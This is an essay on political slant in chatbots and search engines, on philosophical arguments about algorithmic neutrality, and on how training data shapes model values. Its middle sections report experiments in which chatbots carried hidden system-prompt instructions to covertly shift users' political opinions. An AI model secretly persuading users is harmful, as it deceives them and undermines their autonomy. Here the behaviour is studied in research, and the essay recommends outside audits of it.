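Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead in the sample widened from 0.7% to 4.6%, but the increase of 1.5 to 2.3 points is the safer estimate. To calculate the lead, they counted everyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so a person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. They also compared the same people before and after, without the control group.

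Slant may not have caused even this shift. GPT-4 Turbo favoured Biden least in its answers but had the largest effect relative to the control group, and Llama 3 favoured him most but had the smallest. But the differences between models were within the margin of error. Among neutral participants the pattern was reversed, and Llama 3 moved people most. Some Trump supporters reacted against the slant and came to support Trump more strongly. Potter and colleagues say they can't tell which aspects of the conversations changed people's minds.

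Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested default slant more directly. They asked 1,523 US participants whether they supported or opposed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants to answer either after a three-minute conversation with a chatbot or without one. They used the models that leaned furthest conservative or liberal on each topic, chosen from dozens they had already measured. In some conversations the model had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally, while in others the same models had a hidden instruction to argue for a side.

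Models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, slightly away from the side the model leaned to. When the models had the hidden instruction, the effect was 10.6 points larger. The paper's abstract gives an average effect of 3.5 points for "an LLM", but this pools both kinds of conversation, and the instructed ones account for all of it. A reader who saw only the average might wrongly think the experiment showed that everyday chatbots shift votes.

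The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Aldahoul and colleagues declared in advance the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and their data rule out an effect of that size but not a very small one. Their participants could only support or oppose a proposal, so a shift of two points on a 100-point scale would usually have left the answer unchanged. Together, the results suggest that one conversation with an ordinary chatbot moves opinion by between zero and about two points on that scale. Both studies measured opinions straight after the conversation, so neither shows whether small shifts fade or build up over months.

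### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Chatbots instructed to persuade have large effects by the standards of political campaigning. Aldahoul and colleagues compare their results with studies of campaign advertisements, which moved vote choice by 0.7 to 2.3 points on average. They caution that those studies measured support for candidates rather than policies.

In a December 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had people in three countries chat briefly with bots that argued for the candidate they liked less. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations moved people towards that candidate, even shortly before the 2024 US presidential election. In *Science* the same month, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive bots supplied the most information and also the most misinformation. Tailoring arguments to each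 person mattered less, according to Petrova (2025) in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Stray and colleagues also list an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2025) among those in which contact with a language model changed political attitudes.

These findings concern deliberate manipulation by a company, a government or a campaign. They are not evidence that a chatbot's default lean changes votes. But in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, a few lines of instructions hidden from users made the difference between no effect and a ten-point effect, and anyone who controls a chatbot's system prompt could add such lines. So the argument from power still largely holds even if the default slant is harmless.

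### Eight weeks of everyday use

Sceptics object that almost nobody has conversations like these outside an experiment. Researchers pay participants to discuss a political topic with a chatbot, which argues at length. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves said it was unclear whether people would voluntarily keep up demanding political discussions with AI.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the objection during the 2026 midterm campaign. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a confidential instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so in only a sentence or two, at most once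 per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified version, and 632 of them were due to have a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, barely distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved it by 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot measure. The hidden instruction shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

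One reason for the difference was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the conversations in which it had the instruction, and 40% of the participants in those conversations never saw a mention. This was despite the researchers choosing a topic meant to provide plenty of openings and adding an economics news story and suggested questions when exposure proved low. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

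Participants who used the version altered for hidden persuasion also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to make the persuasion stronger and risk losing more users.

Figures on ordinary use support the sceptics as well. In the last week of September 2026, elections and voting made up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01%. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. Commercial chatbots also seldom try openly to change users' opinions. The Center for Information Technology Policy found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers ChatGPT gave to requests for voting advice.

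A small share of conversations can still reach a fair number of people. If someone has ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and each has a 0.5% chance of being about the election, the chance that at least one is about it is about a third. The true share of such users who discuss the election is lower, because political conversations cluster among people who follow politics, but it is well above 0.5%.

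The stealth experiment also tested only a narrow kind of slant, in which the chatbot slipped a political point into conversations about other things. When a user asks about a tariff or a candidate, the whole answer concerns the disputed subject, so more of it can be slanted. In a smaller test closer to this case, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), about half as much as the open conversation about basic income.

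That effect fell to 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks. Nine weeks after the instruction had ended, it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies from chatbot persuasion. They are right about persuasion that depends on a chatbot raising politics uninvited. They chose basic income because opinions on it should be easy to move, and they expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue. But they used only a restrained instruction in the system prompt, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or give it biased sources.

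### From an effect to a number of votes

Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum on basic income, and one company secretly instructs its chatbot to argue for a yes vote. Converting the effect that Velez and colleagues measured into a number of votes takes three steps.

1. Their participants received payment for having at least ten conversations a week, so daily users are the closest match. In a Pew survey, 24% of US adults used chatbots every day. If voters resemble adults in general, and all the daily users choose this company's product, the instruction reaches 2.4 million voters.
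2. In the experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. If half of the 2.4 million already plan to vote yes, only the other 1.2 million can be won over.
3. One percent of 1.2 million is 12,000 votes.

Each vote that moves from no to yes changes the margin by two, so the yes side gains 24,000 votes on its opponents, or 0.24% of the total. That would decide only a very close referendum. The estimate is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval around the 1-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from a loss of about 19,000 yes votes to a gain of about 44,000.

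The result depends heavily on who has the conversation, what kind it is, and when it happens. The last three rows of this table replace the hidden instruction with a single openly persuasive conversation and its 21-point effect. They assume that such a conversation reaches 8% of voters, Pew's figure for the share of US adults who use chatbots for election information, and that its effect fades as quickly as the effect in the social media test.

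| Assumption | Votes gained | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction, all daily users on one chatbot | 12,000 | 0.24 points |
| The same, but the company has only a third of daily users | 4,000 | 0.08 points |
| The same as the first row, but an equally popular rival argues for a no vote | about 0 | about 0 |
| One open conversation, just before the vote | 84,000 | 1.7 points |
| One open conversation, three weeks before the vote | 49,000 | 1.0 point |
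| One open conversation, nine weeks before the vote | 13,000 | 0.3 points |

An open effort just before the vote would have the largest effect but would also be the easiest to notice. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people rated the open conversation as far more biased than one about an unrelated subject.

Estimates for search engines rest on similar assumptions. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported Epstein and Robertson's early estimate that biased rankings could decide Indian races with a projected margin of up to 2.9%. Their method, as they describe it, needs only the share of voters who are undecided and online, and the share of those whom a biased ranking can influence. It doesn't account for the effect fading or for rival influences. Ignoring rival influences is more reasonable for search, where one company dominates, than for chatbots. Ignoring fading is hard to justify for either,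 unless voters keep seeing the biased results until polling day.

### Whether warnings reduce the effect

A label might be enough if people could discount a slant they knew about, but the evidence that they can is mixed. In one of the 2015 search experiments, with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who noticed the bias shifted even further towards the favoured candidate than the rest. This doesn't prove that awareness is useless, because participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. Those who noticed it may have read the results more closely and so taken in more of the one-sided material.

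Particle.news reports that in the autocomplete experiments, disclaimers about possible bias or misinformation did not meaningfully reduce the shift in attitudes. Two 2026 studies of chatbots, cited by Velez and colleagues, are more encouraging. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that language models are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased, and Orchinik and Rand found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against political persuasion by AI. One possible explanation is that readers can't tell from a general disclaimer which way to correct, but can if they believe a chatbot favours the other party.

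Both research groups that studied hidden influence recommend outside monitoring. Epstein and Li point out that search results disappear once the user has seen them, so nobody can later prove that a ranking was biased unless someone kept a copy. Velez and colleagues note that a chatbot can persuade people only by producing persuasive text, so auditors could detect a change by regularly asking it the same questions. Unlike a label, an audit would work even if users noticed nothing.

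## Why no ranking or answer can be free of values

Even a company that doesn't want to sway anyone has to decide which page its search engine puts first and which facts its chatbot mentions. Many critics argue that nobody can make such decisions without relying on values, so neutrality is impossible. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) gives the most thorough version of this argument and explains why it weakens complaints about bias less than people tend to assume.

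### Neutrality relative to an aim

Phillips-Brown starts with ordinary cases. A tour guide whose job is to show visitors the local sights keeps taking them to shops that pay him a commission. A photocopier will not copy banknotes. Neither does its job neutrally, because something outside the job, the guide's income or the protection of the currency, affects the result.

Under the definition generalised from these cases, a system is neutral only if external values, those not part of its aim, play no role in what it produces. A search engine aims at relevance, so it is neutral only if relevance alone affects its ranking. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used much the same idea when he told the US Congress in 2018 that Google delivers results "in a neutral way", according to what it judges most relevant.

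In response to the objection that Google aims at profit, the philosopher Jessie Munton argues that making money is a goal of the companies that run search engines but not part of what a search engine is for. Similarly, the task of a photocopier designed not to copy banknotes is still to copy. Without this distinction, an engine that sold its top places to the highest bidder would count as perfectly neutral if its owner's goal was to make money.

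This kind of neutrality demands more than not taking sides. A search engine that ranks slow-loading pages lower only to spare users the wait takes no side in any public disagreement, but it isn't neutral by this definition because loading speed isn't part of a page's relevance. The definition gives only a necessary condition for neutrality, but that is enough for an impossibility argument, since a system that can't meet the condition can't be neutral.

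### Why relevance cannot settle the order

Phillips-Brown lists four dimensions of relevance: whether a page is about the topic, how prominent its subject is in people's minds, how similar its subject is to the topic, and how much information it gives. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". Page A explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes Hortense, an unremarkable storm. Page B is a short piece about Hurricane Katrina. Page C is an article about roof repairs that briefly mentions hurricanes. The table gives the pages invented scores on three dimensions, with popularity standing for prominence, and combines the scores using two sets of weights.

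| Page | Aboutness | Popularity | Informativeness | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

A ranks first under the first set of weights, and B ranks first under the second. A scores 0.4 higher than B on both aboutness and informativeness, and 0.7 lower on popularity. If popularity gets a weight of *w*, the other two dimensions share 1 − *w*, so A's lead is 0.4(1 − *w*) − 0.7*w*, or 0.4 − 1.1*w*. A therefore ranks first only if popularity gets less than about 36% of the weight.

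The idea of relevance doesn't determine whether a search engine should rank result A above result B. Phillips-Brown compares the problem to deciding which of two basketball players is more skilled when one dribbles better and the other shoots better. There is no right way to weigh dribbling against shooting, so neither player is more skilled overall, and they aren't equally skilled either. He calls such things incomparable. A and B are incomparable in relevance, yet the engine has to put one of them first. The aim of relevance therefore underdetermines the order, and some other value has to complete it.

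Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, whom Phillips-Brown cites, dispute that options are incomparable because they are judged on several dimensions. They argue that such comparisons do have answers. If they are right, one weighting is correct and a neutral ranking is possible in principle. But an engineer with no way to discover the correct weighting would still need some reason to choose 0.3 over 0.4.

Engineers still make a value choice when they adjust a ranker until its results match assessors' ratings or users' clicks, even if they seldom set weights by hand. If 70 in every 100 people who type "hurricane" prefer page B to page A, an engine tuned to clicks will put B first, even for the 30 who would rather have had A, unless it can distinguish the two groups. Serving the majority is a sensible policy, but it doesn't follow from relevance.

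Counting links does not make a ranking free of values either. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that Google's PageRank ignores what a page contains, so an encyclopaedia entry on giraffes may rank below a video of someone dancing in a giraffe costume. The primer calls a search engine "a distortion machine, by design", and asks whether a "correct" ranking algorithm always exists. If the answer is no, "distortion" is the wrong word, because a ranking can distort the order of pages only if they have a true order.

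The argument proves less than its conclusion suggests. It shows that relevance alone can never produce a complete ranking, but not that the external value that decides between A and B must be political or commercial. An engineer might give popularity a low weight because this makes the software faster or the rules easier to explain.

### Leaving the choice to the searcher or to chance

Perhaps the searcher's purpose supplies the missing weights. A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks over other targets. If the question were typed into a search engine, the most relevant pages for the priest would be about Sutton's character and upbringing, while an aspiring robber would need pages about how much robberies yield and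 the risk of prison.

Phillips-Brown agrees that relevance depends on purpose and that some purposes settle the weights completely. But a child who looks up hurricanes out of curiosity wants to explore the topic rather than find a particular fact, and that purpose gives no reason to prefer results about how storms form to results about Katrina. He suspects that many searches are partly like this.

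The objection is stronger for chatbots, because their users often write several sentences about what they want. A chatbot has few judgments to make when someone asks how many people Hurricane Katrina killed. But people who want neutrality tend to care most about open questions, such as what to make of an immigration bill, and the user's purpose gives the least guidance on those questions.

Even a random choice, which seems to favour nobody, depends on a decision about what to be neutral between. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from the six names, each candidate has a 1/6 chance, but the chance that a Republican gets the interview is 4/6. If it first draws a party and then a name from that party, each party has a 1/2 chance, but each Democrat has a 1/4 chance and each Republican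 only 1/8. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both.

Pages A and B raise the same difficulty, because two fair ways of drawing the weights at random favour different pages. One treats every set of three weights that add up to one as equally likely, and it puts A first about 60% of the time. The other draws popularity's weight evenly from between zero and one and lets the other two dimensions share the rest, and it puts A first only 36% of the time.

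### What a composed answer has to settle

Phillips-Brown briefly extends the argument to systems that answer questions directly. These systems have far more to decide than a ranker does. Suppose a user asks what a proposed tram line would mean for her city, ten facts bear on the question, and a short answer has room for four. A chatbot can choose four of the ten facts in 210 ways and order each set in 24 ways, which gives 5,040 possible answers even before it chooses the wording.

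Many of these answers would be poor, for instance because they omitted the cost, but plenty would be equally accurate and relevant. One might open with the 12 minutes a day that commuters would save, another with the £400 million price. An answer might give two sentences to the benefits and one to the disruption, or the reverse. It might call the money "investment" or "spending", and might leave out the shopkeepers who would lose customers during the building work. Each choice could sway a reader slightly, and aiming to answer the question isn't enough to decide any of them.

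Chatbots also have several aims at once. Phillips-Brown describes algorithms that help judges decide whom to detain before trial by combining the risk that a defendant will commit a crime with the risk that he will miss court. When one defendant is more likely to offend and another is more likely to miss court, the two aims conflict over who should get the higher score. Accuracy and brevity conflict similarly, since each qualification a chatbot adds to its answer about the tram's cost makes the answer more accurate but longer.

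Vague categories create a further gap. Phillips-Brown asks how likely abuse must be before an algorithm labels a child in foster care as at "high risk" if she returns to her family. The answer could be 10%, 20% or 50%, and the aim of sorting children by risk doesn't determine which. The same question arises when a chatbot has to say whether the tram "will", "will probably" or "might" go over budget.

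The meaning of some words, such as "here", also depends on who is speaking and where. Cato Unbound's *“Neutrality” Isn’t Neutral* (2017) uses this feature of language, called deixis, to argue that language always carries a standpoint. A chatbot that calls a company "foreign" is speaking from the standpoint of some country. But having a standpoint isn't the same as taking a side, and a reader abroad may simply find the word confusing.

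Chatbots pick words partly at random, which creates another problem. Fisher and colleagues note that a model could be neutral on average and still biased in a particular answer. If a chatbot opened with the case for the tram in half its answers and the case against it in the other half, an auditor who read a thousand answers would find it balanced, but each user would see only one order.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that neutrality is harder for software than for governments because software designers have to make so many more decisions. In *Lecture I* (2024), he says that a state can be neutral in its reasons, if not in its effects, partly because legislators leave so much alone. They can ban fraud without deciding how a shopkeeper arranges her window. The designers of an online market, however, have to decide what every buyer sees, and they may not have a neutral reason for each decision.

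### Values that override the aim and values that supplement it

If every engine relies on external values, complaints about bias may seem pointless. The philosopher Louise Antony raised this worry about bias in knowledge generally: "If bias is ubiquitous and ineliminable... what are we complaining about?" Phillips-Brown answers by separating two roles that an external value can play.

An external value overrides relevance when it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one. Page C scores below A on every dimension, so no set of weights could put C first. If an engine puts C first because the roofing company buys advertisements, the owner's profit has overridden relevance. The European Union accused Google of doing this in favour of its own shopping service. An external value supplements relevance when it decides between incomparable pages. If the engine puts A above B because A's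 publisher buys advertisements, profit has supplemented relevance.

An engine never has to put C above A, so it can meet a demand to stop overriding. It can't meet a demand to stop supplementing, because some external value has to help decide between A and B. But a person can still object to the use of profit, since the engine could have used another value.

An unbiased judgement of relevance is often available. Pages about the basketball player LeBron James are more relevant to a search for his name than Phillips-Brown's academic home page, whatever weights anyone uses. This answers the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who wrote that an accusation of bias implies an unbiased judgement of relevance, and that there is none.

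Values can override relevance or supplement it, and either can be good or bad. An engine rightly overrides relevance when it refuses to return images of child abuse to people looking for them. When someone searches for "suicide", pages that describe methods and pages that try to dissuade the reader may be incomparable in relevance. An engine that ranks the dissuading pages first supplements relevance with the value of preserving life. People disagree about other cases. Critics have faulted Google both for showing antisemitic sites to American users who searched for "jew" and for not showing them to German users.

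Phillips-Brown thinks fairness also depends on market conditions. If forty search engines each had less than 3% of the market, it might be fair for some to openly put their own products first, because users could easily go elsewhere. The same conduct is unfair in an engine that dominates the market. He concludes that neutrality is "a false ideal and faulty shield", meaning that it isn't worth pursuing for its own sake and that a company can't defend itself by claiming to be neutral, since neutrality is impossible.

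That verdict applies to what Phillips-Brown calls global neutrality, which excludes external values of every kind. Most people who want neutral search engines and chatbots want only that the system not favour a party or an ideology, and would not mind if it favoured pages that load quickly. Phillips-Brown calls this local neutrality, which excludes only values of a certain kind, and he accepts that it is possible.

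Local neutrality still leaves room for complaint, because a rule chosen for neutral reasons can favour one side, as in the runway example. If a high weight for popularity pushes a small party far down the results, the party can fairly object that the designers could just as well have chosen a lower weight. A party whose pages are less relevant under every set of weights has no such complaint. To answer the small party, a company would have to explain why it chose its weights, not just say that it had no political motive. Phillips-Brown suspects that every weighting favours some party, but leaves this for others to show.

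*Search Plurality* (2025), which builds on his argument, proposes relying less on a single ranking by showing searchers a range of relevant categories as well as a list of pages. The curious child could then choose between the science of hurricanes and the harm they do to people. The engine would still have to select and arrange the categories, but she would at least see that there was a choice.

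### Value judgements in science

Phillips-Brown models the argument on a much older one about science. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't keep moral and political values out of their conclusions, though many people thought good scientists did. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

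Suppose that wrongly accepting a hypothesis is *c* times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Accepting it then does less expected harm than rejecting it only if its probability is above *c*/(*c* + 1). If *c* is 4 for the buckles and 999 for the drug, the thresholds are 80% and 99.9%. The evidence can supply the probability, but somebody has to judge how bad each mistake would be.

The same applies to chatbots. A model might assign a 95% probability both to an actor having appeared in a certain film and to a mushroom being safe to eat. It could reasonably present the first as fact, but it should not present the second that way.

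The standard objection to Rudner's argument is that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave decisions to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 95% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, which again requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough. His answer isn't convincing, because a person can be fairly confident of something without accepting a claim about exactly how confident she should be. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her case concerns the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. In this respect a chatbot is more like an adviser than a researcher, because it has to put uncertain evidence into ordinary words for people who will act on them.

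In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that values can't be kept out completely even when scientists are justifying their claims, but she limits their role. Values may help settle how much evidence is enough, but they may not replace evidence. By this standard, a chatbot may require strong evidence before calling a mushroom safe, but it may not call a vaccine dangerous because the chatbot's owner opposes vaccination.

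Judgements that depend on values can still be objective. For Rudner, objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, because they cannot control judgements they make without noticing. Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), treats objectivity as a property of communities. On her account, a field is objective to the extent that people with different assumptions can criticise its results and its members respond to the criticism. By either standard, a company that publishes its criteria and answers its critics is more objective than one that says it has no values, even if both produce the same rankings.

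### Is talk of neutral technology a cover for power?

Some critics argue more broadly that computer systems serve those who already have power and that calling these systems neutral hides this. Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is a classic version of the argument. His examples include the mechanical tomato harvester, which cost so much that it favoured large farms over small ones, although nobody designed it to drive small farmers out of business. Phillips-Brown takes a system's aim as given and asks whether the system pursues it neutrally, but Winner's example shows that the aim itself can favour some people. A chatbot meant to give one quick answer may suit users who want to save time and hurt the publishers whose pages they no longer visit, however neutrally it pursues that aim.

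Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), sort biases into those that come from existing social attitudes, from technical limits, and from using a system in a setting its designers did not expect. One of their examples is an airline booking system that gave its owners' flights the best places on travel agents' screens. They count a system as biased only if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people, so a system can rely on external values without being biased in their sense. Their work helps people find particular faults, many of which designers can fix, but they do not try to prove that all systems are biased.

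Two recent papers focus on the people behind the systems. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) argues that designers build ideals into an algorithm, including ideals about which results are possible, and that reformers should look beyond the algorithm to those who research, train and deploy it. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes how selling advertisements against keywords turned the search engine into an economic platform. It adds that when search companies began to fight spam, people came to see them as entitled to judge which pages were truly relevant and which only appeared to be.

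This history shows that owners have interests and the means to pursue them, but not that those interests decide every result. For example, removing a network of fake pages that link to one another helps both the search company and nearly everyone who searches.

The charge of concealment depends on how companies use the word "neutral". Phillips-Brown cites interviews with 51 Facebook employees, which found that the idea of a neutral platform was "almost like a religious tenet" there. Many who repeated it were therefore probably sincere, though sincere belief can still discourage questions. Outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence when a company calls itself neutral, but the claim can serve the company's interests and still be true, at least if it means local neutrality.

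The most common argument, that people make algorithms and people have biases, shows only that values often influence algorithms. A defender of neutrality can admit this and still ask everyone to try harder. Rudner called the corresponding argument about science, that a scientist is a human being full of preferences, "utterly too frail". The argument from incomparable pages is stronger because it applies even to a designer with no biases.

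### More or less neutral

Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, one answer may be more neutral than another. Joseph Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues rely on this remark when they recommend that developers approximate neutrality. But Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, reads Raz's book as an argument that a state can't even approximate neutrality.

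Measuring degrees of neutrality requires a baseline. Raz defines neutrality as helping or hindering two parties equally, and gives the example of Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay traded with neither country, but might have been able to sell them something that only one of them lacked. Staying out was neutral compared with what Uruguay was already doing, but it hurt the country with the shortage compared with what Uruguay could have done. Raz sees no rational ground for preferring either baseline. Wojciech Sadurski replies that the right baseline is what the warring parties could reasonably expect, and neither expected help from Uruguay. Iwasa answers that reasonable expectations differ too.

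Iwasa adds an arithmetical argument. If one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Providing 1,000 units would come close, but nobody wants that. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every political question would be neutral but useless. The argument is valid, but it assumes that neutrality requires equal distance from everyone, which people who want a balanced answer rarely ask for.

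The baseline problem is more serious, but it doesn't make every comparison meaningless. Suppose 80% of the public supports a proposal. By one baseline, a neutral answer gives each side half the space. By another, it gives supporters 80%. An answer that gives supporters 60% is closer to the first baseline than one that gives them 90%, but further from the second, so which answer is more neutral depends on the baseline. By either baseline, however, an answer that gives supporters 90% is more neutral than one that gives them 100%, and 60% is more neutral than 30%. As with relevance, only some pairs of answers can be compared.

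The reason for wanting neutrality can help in choosing a baseline. *Neutrality, Political* says that whether neutrality requires neutral reasons or equal effects must depend on the deeper values behind the principle. If the purpose is to keep the trust of two hostile camps, there is a strong case for giving them equal space. If it is to protect users' autonomy, showing them what an answer leaves out may matter more than how many words each side gets.

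A company therefore can't owe its users an answer free of values, but it can have a duty to avoid giving an answer when an equally useful one would be more neutral by every reasonable baseline. Where baselines rank the answers differently, it can say which baseline it used and why.

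## How training puts values into a language model

Many of the choices that shape a chatbot's answers happen during training. Publishers choose whether to let software copy their pages, engineers choose which pages to keep, and paid raters or other models select the better answers. Few of these people mean to give a chatbot opinions, but their choices affect what it is likely to write about immigration or abortion.

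### Whose text the collections contain

Most large collections of training text start from the data of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. A Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of this data. More than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, came from Common Crawl.

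No crawler can fetch the whole web, so Common Crawl decides what to fetch partly by harmonic centrality. To calculate a site's score, it counts the links needed to reach that site from every other site, then adds up one divided by each count. A thousand sites that link directly to a newspaper add 1,000 to its score. If the same sites need three links to reach a village association's site, they add about 333 to its score. The rule is sensible, but it favours writers whom other website owners have already noticed.

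W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates that it accounts for 20% of web pages, barely ahead of Chinese at 19%. Part of the gap may come from counting pages instead of sites, since one site can offer several languages. The choice of sites also matters. When OBDILCI counts only the million most visited sites, its figure for Chinese drops below 3%, so a collection built from popular sites probably has a much smaller share of Chinese than the web as a whole.

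Developers have often trained language models on a larger share of English than they found in the available text. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* that English made up over 93% of GPT-3's training text. About 26% of internet users use English, according to *Whose Facts Count?* (2026).

The imbalance between regions is larger. In 2026, 29.7% of Common Crawl's pages have European web address endings such as .de, 8.9% have Asian ones and 0.6% have African ones. Another 45% use .com or .net and could come from anywhere. Asia's share has more than tripled since 2016 and Africa's has more than doubled, but Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. Africa is slightly better represented on Wikipedia, another standard source. All 53 African languages together account for less than 5% of its articles, according to the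 *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), while English alone accounts for just over 10%.

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to link documents to countries. They could place a quarter of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections built from Common Crawl. British English was the largest group, with 1.33 billion documents, probably because so many American sites end in .com, which doesn't identify a country. Chichewa in Malawi had 546 documents. In about a third of the language-and-country groups large enough to analyse, a single website supplied more than half of the text. In 83 groups, one site supplied all of it, typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produced machine translations. A model may therefore learn about a small country mainly from what one site's owner chose to publish.

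Language is only a rough guide to values, because people in India and Nigeria write in English too. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the topics of English-language pages from India and the United States and found a distance of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they split one country's pages at random, the two halves were nearly always less than 0.002 apart. Individual topic labels are unreliable, but the difference between the countries is too large to be noise.

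In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a larger collection of text isn't necessarily more diverse, because the same kinds of people write most of it. For example, OpenAI built the training text for GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Surveys had found that about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men and nearly as many were under 30. Adding more pages from such a source leaves the views of dominant groups overrepresented. Bender and colleagues also warned that training text stays fixed as opinions change, so a model can preserve attitudes that a society has begun to abandon.

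Publishers have started to change the mix of training data by opting out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the instructions that 3,668 news outlets give to crawlers. Of the outlets that a media-rating site classes as politically neutral, 58% disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55% disallowed it, compared with 4% of those rated low.

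Bouchaud and Ramaciotti calculate that the share of FineWeb's text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They report larger increases on other measures and don't claim that blocking was the cause. Companies can also pay for access to sites that would otherwise block their crawlers. *Le Monde* and the *Wall Street Journal* admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals and block others, so two chatbots may have learned from different newspapers.

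### What the filters discard

Raw web text is full of spam, menus and duplicates, so engineers filter it. One common method is to train a small program on examples of good writing, then use it to pick out similar pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI's examples were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended.

Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. The scores did not track factual accuracy, so the filter partly rewarded a style of writing that some pupils have more chance to learn.

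Modest differences in scores can change a collection a lot. Suppose two groups of writers supply equal amounts of text, and a filter keeps 30% of the first group's pages and 10% of the second's. The first group then supplies three-quarters of what remains, even though no engineer compared the groups.

Another method removes pages that come from blocklisted websites or contain blocklisted words. Google used it to build C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl from 2019. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the English part of C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an audit which found that such rules disproportionately exclude text by and about minorities. For instance, a filter for sexual words removes pornography but can also remove a forum where gay teenagers advise each other.

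Language models now help choose the text used to train later models. To make FineWeb-Edu, a collection of "educational" web pages, Hugging Face had a model score half a million snippets from 0 to 5, then used a smaller program to score the rest of the larger FineWeb collection. Only about a tenth of recent FineWeb text reaches the required score of 3. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which is a good reason to use the filter. But what the first model scored as educational then affects what every model trained on it learns.

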